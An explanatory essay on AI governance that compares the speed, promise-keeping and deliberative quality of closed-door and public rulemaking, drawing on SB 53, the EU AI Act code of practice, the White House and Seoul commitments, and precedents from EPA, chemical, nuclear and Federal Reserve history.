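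Wiener then added the central safety provisions to SB 53 on 9 July. They require large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The bill also protects employee whistleblowers. The legislature passed it 66 days later, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

Those 66 days are fewer than the 78 that the White House needed for its voluntary commitments, although the California text was public and has legal force. But that comparison alone would be just as misleading, because California took 600 days to get a law, counting from the introduction of SB 1047. Most of the argument took place before July 2025, and Wiener had learned from the earlier bill what the governor would not accept.

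Private promises may have helped too. By 2025 many large developers had already promised governments that they would publish safety plans, and a law is easier to accept when it requires existing practice. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a few days before it passed. Voluntary agreements can therefore speed up legislation, although critics fear that they will delay it.

New York's legislature was quicker at first, passing the RAISE Act 99 days after Assembly member Alex Bores introduced it. The act also requires safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December. The changes she negotiated privately with legislators brought the bill closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million.

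The private stage in New York lasted about six months, nearly twice as long as the public one. Some of that time was spent waiting, because New York bills often reach the governor late in the year. Still, negotiating in private did not make the remaining disagreement easy to settle, even with only a handful of people involved.

### How Europe wrote its code of practice

Much of the work on the EU AI Act took place in private, though the Act is usually the first example given of a slow, open process. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published a proposal in April 2021. The European Parliament and the member states' governments each worked out a position, and their negotiators then met behind closed doors to reconcile them. The last round took three days in December 2023.

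The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when the bill was well advanced. A month before the final deal, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for such models and asked for self-regulation instead. Public consultation caused neither the new technology nor the dispute among governments.

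The compromise left the details to a code of practice. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how the models work and to have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. A company can use the code to show that it meets these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

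Nearly a thousand participants from AI companies, universities, civil society groups and copyright holders' organisations joined the opening online meeting on 30 September 2024. The Commission gave the drafting to thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They worked in four groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. The drafts were public, and participants could comment on each one in writing.

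The chairs also held separate workshops with the companies that build the models. There is a good practical reason for this, since these companies know what a safety test costs and which information would help an attacker. But the workshops gave the firms subject to the rules a way to influence those rules that most other participants lacked. In April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that the companies had privileged access, while civil society groups had only crowded online meetings.

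Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested for a different reason. The third draft, published in March 2025, made it optional for companies to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Copyright holders thought the code gave them too little protection.

The companies were unhappy as well. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in February 2025 that Meta would not sign the code as it then stood. Google criticised the drafts for going beyond the Act's requirements. Complaints from both sides make it hard to argue that either side wrote the code, though they do not prove that the chairs found the right balance.

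The dates of the drafts give some idea of where the time went:

| Stage | Date | Days since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Opening meeting | 30 September 2024 | – |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 45 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 35 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 82 |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | 121 |

A process with a thousand participants produced its first full draft in 45 days, less time than the White House took to produce its framework, though that draft was fairly general. The longest delay came in the four months after the third draft, when the chairs had to settle the points on which companies, campaigners and legislators still disagreed. The Commission published no fourth draft during that time. The code came 69 days after the Act's deadline of 2 May, and most of the delay arose in the least open part of the process.

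Companies that had signed the code by the beginning of August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. Google signed but warned that the rules might slow AI development in Europe. Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The open process therefore failed to win over every important company, whereas the White House had won Meta's agreement in private talks in 2023 by asking for much less.

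The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission had said that until then it would work with signatories that were acting in good faith but had not yet fully implemented the code. From that date it could demand information and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever was higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

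For most of 2026 the code worked mainly through cooperation, and by early December the Commission had held its full powers for only four months. Fines became possible 671 days after the opening meeting, a video call with a thousand people. That is slow for a technology that changes every few months, but no company has to fear a fine of that size for ignoring the White House accord.

### Affected parties at the bargaining table

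In all these comparisons, the private and open processes produced very different things, which makes it hard to compare their speed. A better test would compare similar rules from one agency, some negotiated with the affected parties and some not. American environmental regulation comes close to providing one.

US agencies normally draft a rule themselves, publish it, take comments and then issue a final version. In negotiated rulemaking, which Congress formally authorised in 1990, an agency first sets up a committee of companies, campaign groups and other affected parties to bargain over the draft. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* (2006), the committee normally has no more than 25 members, who must agree unanimously unless they decide otherwise. The agency does not have to adopt the result, and it still has to publish the proposed rule for comment.

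Supporters expected negotiated rulemaking to save time and prevent lawsuits. In *Assessing Consensus*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese (1997) checked both claims. He found that federal agencies had completed only 35 negotiated rules between 1983 and 1996, fewer than one in a thousand of their rules. Twelve came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had used the method most.

An earlier study found that four negotiated EPA rules took 778 days on average, about eleven months less than the 1,108-day average for the agency's more substantial rules in general. Coglianese looked at all twelve negotiated rules and got an average of 1,013 days, which reduced the difference to about three months. When he added three unfinished negotiations, as if the EPA had completed them at the end of 1996, the average rose to 1,129 days, slightly above the 1,108-day average.

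Even the three-month saving may come from the two studies starting their counts at different points. Coglianese counted from the EPA's public announcement that it intended to negotiate, while the earlier study used internal files that went back further. For the four rules in both studies, his method gave an average of 647 days, 131 fewer than the earlier study's. That gap is larger than the whole saving, which is 95 days (1,013 against 1,108). Negotiation compares better on medians, at 777 days for the twelve finished negotiated rules against 872 for EPA rules generally, but including the three unfinished rules raises the negotiated median to 1,104.

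More surprisingly, he found that companies or other groups had challenged six of the twelve negotiated rules in court. That is 50%, compared with 26% of all EPA rules issued from 1987 to 1991 and 35% of significant rules under two major environmental laws. Officials had long believed that 80% of EPA rules ended up in court, so almost any new method looked like an improvement.

Some challengers had been on the committees, including an asbestos industry association that signed a statement of limited consensus on asbestos in schools and then sued over the final rule. Others had been left out, including three chemical industry associations that went to court after the negotiators of a rule on wood furniture coatings agreed to a list of chemicals "of potential concern". The associations challenged that list.

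Philip Harter, a leading advocate of negotiated rulemaking, disputed the results. In *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, Freeman and Langbein (2000) summarise his argument that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates for some rules and had counted an abandoned negotiation as completed. After making these corrections, Harter found that negotiation cut the time by about 32%. He also said that none of the rules challenged in court matched what the committee had agreed, so the lawsuits were not evidence that consensus had failed.

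Harter has a point about abandoned negotiations if the aim is to measure how well bargaining works when it succeeds. But an official choosing a method doesn't know whether bargaining will succeed, and has to allow for the time lost if it fails. Harter's argument about lawsuits is harder to accept, because the dispute over furniture coatings concerned something the negotiators had agreed to include.

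Schuck and Kochevar later reviewed this debate in *Reg Neg Redux* (2014). Although Schuck had proposed an early version of negotiated rulemaking in 1979, they concluded that nobody had thoroughly refuted the main practical criticisms of it. They also thought that Coglianese's samples might be too small for firm conclusions, and that the EPA might have picked unusually difficult rules to negotiate. Coglianese had found that the agency tended to pick narrower rules with fewer parties, which should have made negotiation look faster. A separate 1999 study, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that negotiation had no discernible effect on the time between a proposed rule and a final one.

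There is therefore little evidence that bargaining with affected parties saves much time overall. Whether secrecy saves time is less clear, because the committees generally had to meet in public. The EPA's negotiators might have agreed sooner in private, but the agency would still have had to publish a draft, answer comments and face lawsuits from people left out of the talks.

Negotiation had other benefits. Freeman and Langbein report that participants learned more and were more satisfied with the resulting rules than participants in ordinary rulemaking. However, satisfaction measures whether the rules were acceptable to those who negotiated them. Negotiation was also demanding, and 42% of environmental groups said that deciding whether to take part had been difficult, compared with 23% of businesses. Speeding up such talks could widen that gap, since a small group has fewer people to send.

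### What slows a process down?

An open process adds some time because people need a few weeks to read a draft and comment on it, and somebody then has to read the comments. With three public drafts, this may have added two or three months to the EU code. That delay cannot explain much of the difference between 17 days and 961.

How long a negotiated rule takes depends greatly on its subject. The shortest negotiation, over drawbridges on the Chicago River, led to a final rule in 179 days. The longest, over protecting farmworkers from pesticides, took 2,528 days, and one of the parties walked out. Both followed the same basic procedure and met in public.

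Adding parties makes agreement harder mainly when each of them can block it. The thousand participants in the EU code could comment but not veto, so the chairs could keep writing. In the AI Act talks, by contrast, objections from three large governments endangered the deal. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic only have to persuade one another in their private talks on a standards body, yet they had published no standard by December.

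Legally binding rules take longer for two reasons. They require steps such as votes and a period for companies to prepare, and they give people a reason to argue over the exact wording. A company that can ignore a promise later has less need to argue about it now. The ninety-minute order to Anthropic was an exception because the government didn't ask for agreement.

Disagreement is probably the largest cause of delay, and making the text legally binding makes it worse. Private talks can postpone a disagreement by leaving it out of the text, but somebody has to settle it later, as the companies found in December when they had to put dates on the accord. Poggiali (2025), in *Solidarity, Not Speed, for AI Governance*, defends "strategic slowness" as a way to ensure consultation and inclusion. That is a reasonable defence of the weeks people spend reading drafts, but not of the year the EU waited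 before it could enforce its rules. A government in a hurry could save more time by narrowing the subject and setting a firm deadline than by keeping the drafts secret.

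## Do companies keep promises made this way?

Companies have kept some of the promises they made to governments in private talks, but outsiders can confirm only about half of what sixteen of them promised the White House. The next major set of promises, made in Seoul in 2024, has a similar record. By mid-2026, four leading labs had also weakened their pledges to stop work on a model that became too dangerous. It is much harder to say how far negotiating in private is to blame.

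### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. The promise on societal risks, for example, became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They used each signatory's public record to answer all 30 questions, which gave 480 answers.

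A company scored a point only if it had published the evidence itself by the end of 2024. News reports, leaks and outside analyses did not count. Two of the researchers scored all 480 items separately, and the whole group settled the 117 on which they disagreed. That is almost one item in four, which is a lot for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the promises.

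The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that joined that September averaged about 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to comply, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to what it promised. If so, high scores may partly reflect what companies were already doing before they signed.

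| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses of its models | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Test for all the dangers the commitments list | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect disloyal insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI's nature and limits | 0 |

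Every company reported what its models could do, which is also good advertising.

Of the eight commitments, the one on watermarking and provenance had the best average, at 92%. Many companies got those points automatically because they made no audio or image models, but the eight that did still averaged 84%. Protection of model weights had the worst average, at 17%, and eleven companies scored nothing for it. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws averaged 34%. That is odd, because companies have no reason to hide a reward scheme that works only if people know about it.

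### What public evidence can miss

Companies promised to publish reports in only one of the eight commitments. A company that guards its model weights well may not want to disclose its methods, since that could help thieves, and it may not be allowed to reveal what it shares with a government. A score of zero therefore means that the researchers found no adequate public proof, and the company may still have acted on the commitment.

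Weight protection and information sharing, the two areas with the best excuse for secrecy, account for seven of the 30 questions. If all sixteen companies had secretly done everything they promised in both areas, the average would rise from 53% to about 68%. By this rough calculation, secrecy in those areas could explain up to about a third of the shortfall. Companies may also have done unpublished work in other areas, but they would usually gain by publishing that work.

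A year after the first promises, a reporter for *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the answers showed progress on testing and watermarking, but less on sharing information and on reporting by outsiders. These results were much like those of the previous check, even though the companies could mention unpublished work.

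Scoring can also be too generous. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. And hidden evidence can make a company look worse. METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring in 2026 after seeing examples the company had withheld from the public.

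The larger gap is that nobody knows what the sixteen companies would have done without their promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that those who sign future commitments publish a report after six months, partly to show what has changed.

### The Seoul commitments

Governments had reason to doubt voluntary promises before the Seoul summit. At the British summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to allow testing of their models before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given Britain's testing institute that access.

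Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, which the UK and South Korea hosted online on 21 and 22 May 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* also lists signatories from outside the United States, such as Samsung and Naver (South Korea), G42 (United Arab Emirates) and Zhipu.ai (China). Others joined later, and by February 2025 the UK government's official list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), included twenty companies.

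Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how it will manage severe risks. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below the threshold, as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). This was stricter than anything in the White House commitments.

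The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before they signed. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published in the last days before the deadline, and xAI produced only a draft. By May 2025 twelve companies had a framework, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). The other eight signatories, including all three Chinese companies, still had none that autumn.

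Twelve out of twenty is a poor result for a promise that a company could keep by publishing a single document. But the late rush before Paris is some of the best evidence that a voluntary promise can change what companies do. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks only as the date approached when everyone could see whether they had one. They might have published them eventually anyway, since the EU was already writing its code of practice.

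### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

It is easier to check whether a company has published a framework than whether it has followed one. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a safety report. It called the release experimental, published a short description of the model about three weeks later, and added a fuller one at the end of April. In August sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it had kept them.

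The Seoul text calls for public transparency but sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model, so both sides could find some support in it. The critics had the stronger argument on substance, because a safety report is most useful before people start using the model, and calling a release "experimental" doesn't reduce the number of people who use it. But no official or independent body was responsible for deciding who was right, and the only consequence for Google was some bad publicity.

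### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the twelve published documents with standard practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It used 65 weighted criteria, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and decides who is responsible. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

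These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, and AI companies have had only a few years to develop methods that other industries built up over decades. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies already do. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The frameworks' wording is more worrying than their scores. Most companies write that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate", and several measure their own risk against what competitors are doing. Commitments worded this way are hard to break. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the documents are more useful for a company's own planning than for holding it to account. They judged only the text, so a company may in practice be more or less careful than its framework requires.

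Legislators have since given some of these documents legal force. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined for violating its own framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. The law gives companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to include as few testable commitments as possible.

### Pledges that labs have weakened

The newest broad scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and the companies' survey answers up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Their scores were 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 on a scale where an A is worth 4, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral (France), DeepSeek (China) and xAI (US) failed. Mistral and Zhipu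 (now Z.ai) had both signed at Seoul but still had no full framework.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some of them now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. That is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which had no exception for a company whose rivals carried on. The reviewers urged Anthropic to reverse this change, which came with an overhaul of its safety policy. The four companies had also gradually abandoned earlier bans on military uses of their models.

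Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable. The timing fits the prisoner's dilemma. A company gives up little by promising a pause while the danger is years away, but it risks losing its lead if it keeps the promise when a rival is about to overtake it.

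The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and some of its reviewers, including Stuart Russell, are prominent critics of the labs, so another panel might have given higher grades. However, the changes to the pledges are on the public record and don't depend on the grades. A lab may also still stop after weakening its pledge. Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026, months after it had loosened its rules.

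The four companies at the top of the index all signed the White House commitments, and none of the five below them did. This is the closest thing to a comparison between signatories and non-signatories in AI, but it is weak because the two groups differ in other ways. Three of the five are Chinese and one is French, while the top four are all large American companies with established safety teams, so they might have scored higher without signing anything.

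### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Researchers made a much better comparison in the chemical industry. In December 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association required all its members to adopt Responsible Care, a programme with ten principles and more than 100 recommended practices.

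In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox asked whether members of the programme then cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They could answer this because US law requires factories to report their toxic emissions. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, including years before the programme began. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members, and they owned about a third of the plants.

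A large plant naturally emits more than a small one, and some chemicals are far more poisonous than others. King and Lenox therefore proceeded in four steps:

1. They multiplied the weight of each chemical a plant released by a measure of how toxic it is, and added up the results.
2. For each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit.
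3. They scored each plant by how far it was above or below that estimate, and combined the scores of a company's plants.
4. They compared how members' and non-members' scores changed from one year to the next.

Members started out dirtier than similar companies and improved more slowly. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant, partly because this method relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about saying that membership made companies worse, but more confident that it had not made them better.

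The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over those years. After 1990, non-members cut theirs faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention toward companies outside it. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, or made progress in areas the data do not cover, such as preparing for accidents.

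The programme's design makes the result less surprising. Each company chose its own targets, and could in principle satisfy the waste-reduction rule by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress and reported it to the association, which had not expelled any company for falling short. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Membership could therefore hide careless companies, because outsiders found it harder to tell them from careful ones.

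The AI safety frameworks share much of this design, since each company sets its own thresholds and usually judges for itself whether it has reached them. King and Lenox could check companies against ten years of emissions data that the law required them to report, whereas Wang and colleagues had to rely on what AI companies chose to publish.

### Nuclear power and the confidential grades

The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO is the best-known success of self-regulation, and it is also very secretive. For *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees read dozens of its inspection reports and drew on the accounts of utility executives. The title comes from one of these executives, who told his fellow chief executives that each company was a hostage of every other because an accident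 at one plant could finish the whole industry.

INPO sends a team of about twenty people, many of them on loan from other utilities, to each plant for two weeks. It then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year it gathers the chief executives in a private room and shows them one another's grades, a practice one executive called "management by embarrassment".

At first INPO sent its inspection reports to every company in the industry. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, quote Rees, who had seen these early reports himself, as finding that the inspectors were "pulling their punches" because chief executives feared the consequences of a frank report. INPO then began to send each report only to the plant's owner. Its chief executive, James Ellis, later said that discussions had become more candid, though he was defending his own organisation.

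Besides embarrassment, plants face financial and regulatory pressure. The industry's insurance company can see the grades, and it charges well-run plants lower premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can also shut a plant down. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO reported serious problems for years, including workers asleep on the job, and the owner did too little about them. The NRC finally ordered the plant to close. When the owner proposed a plan for reopening, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and the company's top managers soon took early retirement.

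*NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by GAO, Congress's investigative agency, examined whether the regulator had come to rely on this private system. It found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. NRC inspectors had to read INPO's reports at the plants but could not take copies.

The secrecy did have a drawback for the public. In about twelve cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. Unlike INPO's warnings, NRC notices are public, so without them people outside the industry may never have heard that the problem could affect other plants. The GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless. INPO argued that if its own evaluations became public, utilities would become defensive and aim only to meet the legal minimum.

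Nuclear plants became more reliable. They produced less than half of their possible output in the early 1970s and about 91% in 2010, and unplanned shutdowns became rarer, especially at the plants that had been worst. But Taylor and Wolak give several reasons besides INPO: the NRC changed its oversight after the accident, experienced operators took over plants from smaller utilities, and new pricing rules rewarded owners for keeping plants running. Every nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so nobody could compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did. The case for INPO rests on a detailed history and a good safety record, which are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the chemical study.

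AI labs also differ from nuclear utilities in ways that make INPO hard to copy. Utilities mostly served separate regions at regulated prices and had few technical secrets from one another, so they could lend each other inspectors without helping a competitor. OpenAI would give up much more by letting Anthropic's engineers spend two weeks in its laboratories.

### Is the closed door to blame?

Companies negotiated the White House commitments in private and then kept only some of them. The private negotiation could explain this weak record, but the commitments were also voluntary and vague, and nobody had the job of checking them. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need promises that companies drafted in private but could be punished for breaking, and promises that they made in an open process without any penalty. Few such cases are available.

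| | Drafted mainly in private | Drafted with public comment |
|---|---|---|
| **No outside penalties** | White House commitments: public evidence for about half. Responsible Care: members improved no faster than others | No good example in AI |
| **Outside penalties** | INPO's standards, with a regulator and an insurer behind them: good record, uncertain cause | California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice: too recent to score |

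The AI Risk Management Framework comes closest to a company promise made through public deliberation. A US agency wrote it with public comment, but companies never signed it, so they have no promise to keep or break. The accord of September 2026 is not an example either, because it was negotiated behind closed doors, like the White House commitments.

The left-hand column suggests that enforcement matters more than openness. INPO was at least as closed as the chemical association, and the most obvious difference between them is that a poorly run nuclear plant could lose its licence or pay more for insurance. King and Lenox similarly proposed that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders" who can find out what a company is really doing. This is only a hypothesis, because it rests on comparing two industries that differ in many other ways.

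The pause pledges are also evidence against blaming closed-door negotiation when companies fail to keep promises. Labs wrote those pledges into their own published policies and still weakened them, so publication let the public see the change but did not prevent it.

However, private drafting may itself cause weak enforcement. A company that helps to write its own obligations can ask for weaker wording and no inspector, and officials who need its signature may agree. Private drafting would then have led to the missing penalties, and through them to the broken promises. The record of the 2023 talks could show whether this happened, but the White House has never released it.

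## Does closing the door improve the discussion?

People who negotiate in private seem to change their minds more readily and question one another more freely. It is much less certain that they reach better decisions. The best evidence comes from a central bank, where no participant represents a company, so only part of it applies to talks about AI.

### Philadelphia and Paris

In *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (2000), the political theorist Jon Elster compared two eighteenth-century assemblies that wrote constitutions. The fifty-five delegates who drafted the US Constitution in Philadelphia in 1787 met behind closed doors, under a rule of secrecy. The French assembly that began work in 1789 had more than a thousand members and met in front of noisy public galleries. Elster distinguished arguing, in which speakers try to persuade one another with reasons, from bargaining,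 in which they use threats and promises.

He thought the secret debates in Philadelphia were better than the public ones in Paris. Mansbridge and Martin (2013), in *Negotiating Agreement in Politics*, quote him as saying that many of the Philadelphia debates were "remarkably free from cant", while those in Paris were "heavily tainted by rhetoric, demagoguery, and overbidding". James Madison, a delegate in Philadelphia, gave a reason in old age. Men who had committed themselves in public would have felt bound to stay consistent, but in secret "no man felt himself obliged to retain his opinions any longer" than he believed them.

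Elster also saw an advantage in publicity. Speakers find it embarrassing to argue from plain self-interest in front of an audience, so they look for reasons that other people could accept, and may then have to act on them. He called this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". Meeting in private removes the embarrassment and leaves more space for bargaining. In Philadelphia, northern delegates agreed to protect the slave trade until 1808, and southern delegates gave up their demand for a two-thirds majority on shipping laws. The enslaved people harmed by that compromise had no representatives at the convention.

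The two assemblies differed in more than secrecy. The French one was about twenty times as large and met during a revolution. Studies of the Swiss parliament offer a closer comparison because they cover open and closed sessions of one institution. According to Mansbridge and Martin, members showed far more signs of listening to one another in the closed sessions. Size may matter here too, because members may listen better in a small committee than in a full chamber, with or without spectators.

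The Philadelphia delegates also had to publish their full text and win approval from elected state conventions, which debated it for months. A voluntary agreement on AI takes effect when the executives sign it. Philadelphia is therefore a good precedent for drafting in private, but not for skipping the public decision afterwards.

### One closed door, two kinds of deal

Simone Chambers, another political theorist, argued in 2004 that privacy can make reasoning better or worse. Speakers tend to flatter a mass audience and simplify their arguments for it. In private they can test each other's arguments candidly, but they can also fall back on reasons that serve only the people present, since nobody else is there to object.

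Stasavage (2004), in *Open-Door or Closed-Door?*, modelled the case for secrecy formally. In the model, people cannot tell whether their representative is on their side, so a representative who bargains in public can prove loyalty by taking a harder line than he thinks wise. If both sides do this, the talks may collapse even when the people they represent would have preferred a deal. Closed doors remove the incentive to posture, but they also remove one way of catching a representative who favours the other side. A second model, which Stasavage published in 2007, showed that publicity can also distort information, because representatives who care enough about their reputation will say what their supporters already believe, whatever they have learned themselves.

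An example with made-up numbers shows why secrecy is hard to judge from outside. One negotiator, an executive at an AI company, would accept outside testing as part of a sound compromise. The deal is worth 1 to her, but she would lose 2 in standing if investors and colleagues saw her concede. The other, an official, would drop a safeguard to announce an agreement sooner. That deal is also worth 1 to him, and he would lose 2 if anyone saw him do it, but it would leave the public worse off by 3.

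| | Payoff in public | Payoff in private | Effect on the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive accepts a sound compromise | 1 − 2 = −1, so she refuses | 1, so she agrees | Good |
| Official drops a safeguard | 1 − 2 = −1, so he refuses | 1, so he agrees | Loss of 3 |

Both negotiators agree only in private, so both could truthfully say that the deal would have been impossible in public. Defenders of private talks often make this claim, but it doesn't show whether the deal was good.

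Whether secrecy helps on balance depends on what share of the deals that need it are sound. If that share is q, a sound compromise is worth 1 to the public, and an unsound one does 3 units of harm, then secrecy brings the public q − 3(1 − q) on average. This is positive only if q is above three-quarters. If a sound compromise were worth 3, secrecy would help as long as more than half the deals were sound.

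Publishing the text afterwards can stop the bad deal without stopping the good one. Suppose readers of the text have probability c of detecting that the executive gave way and probability d of spotting the missing safeguard. Her expected payoff is now 1 − 2c and his is 1 − 2d, so each goes ahead only if the chance of exposure is below one half. Publication therefore stops only the bad deal if c is below one half and d is above it.

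A final text usually hides who conceded what, so c is probably low. But d may be low too, because it is hard to notice a requirement that somebody deleted from an early draft. Kak could see that competition was missing from the 2023 commitments, but not whether officials had ever asked for it.

### The transcripts in the Federal Reserve's files

The US Federal Reserve accidentally provided an unusually good test. Its rate-setting committee, the Federal Open Market Committee, meets about eight times a year and, when full, consists of seven governors in Washington and the presidents of twelve regional banks. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that typed transcripts of all those meetings were still in the files. The Fed soon agreed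 to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones.

Researchers could therefore compare what members said when they thought nobody would ever read it with what they said once they knew it would be public. The members had not asked for the change, and it surprised nearly all of them. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

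Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used transcripts of 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997 to record whether each member spoke against Greenspan's interest rate proposal at each meeting. They looked at what members said because formal votes hide most disagreement. Between 1970 and 2008, 22% of members' spoken recommendations differed from the final decision, but only 7% of formal votes did. They found that members became less likely to voice dissent after 1993. Their earlier version (2004) reports the same effect on what members said about the likely direction of future policy.

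Stasavage's theory predicts a fall in dissent, but the economy was also changing in the 1990s, and members may have had less to disagree about. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, dealt with this problem by comparing newcomers with veterans. They reasoned that newcomers have more to fear from a published record because people don't yet know their abilities. If publication changed behaviour, it should have changed newcomers' behaviour most, whereas a calmer economy would affect everyone at the same meeting similarly.

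Hansen and colleagues followed the nineteen members serving in late 1993 over the four years before and the four years after. Software sorted the words of the transcripts into forty topics and estimated how much of each speech went to each topic. The researchers also analyzed the two main parts of a meeting separately. In the first, members report on the economy from prepared notes. In the second, they respond to the chairman's proposal and have to improvise more.

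| Average change per member after 1993 | Reports on the economy | Debate on policy |
|---|---|---|
| Words | up 10% (weak evidence) | up 30% |
| Separate statements | no clear change | down 16% |
| Questions | no clear change | down 29% |
| Numbers mentioned | up 53% | up 45% |

Members talked more but interrupted and questioned one another less, which sounds like people reading from a script. Part of the drop may be due to the Fed's editors, who began lightly tidying the transcripts after 1993 and could have removed short interjections.

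Editing cannot easily explain the difference between newcomers and veterans. In the policy debate, newcomers cut their questions more than colleagues with twenty more years at the Fed did, by an extra 52% of the average before publication. They also kept to a narrower range of topics and were slightly more likely to go along with Greenspan. In their prepared reports, however, newcomers used more figures and raised a wider range of topics than before. Hansen and colleagues concluded that publication had made newcomers more timid in debate but had also led them to prepare more thoroughly.

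To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured whether other members later took up the topics a person had raised. After 1993, newcomers became more influential. Their influence on what Greenspan talked about at the next meeting rose by 2% to 12% relative to veterans, depending on the measure. Hansen and colleagues take this as a sign that the gain from preparation outweighed the loss from conformity. That is plausible, though people can take up a topic without learning anything from it. The researchers do not claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

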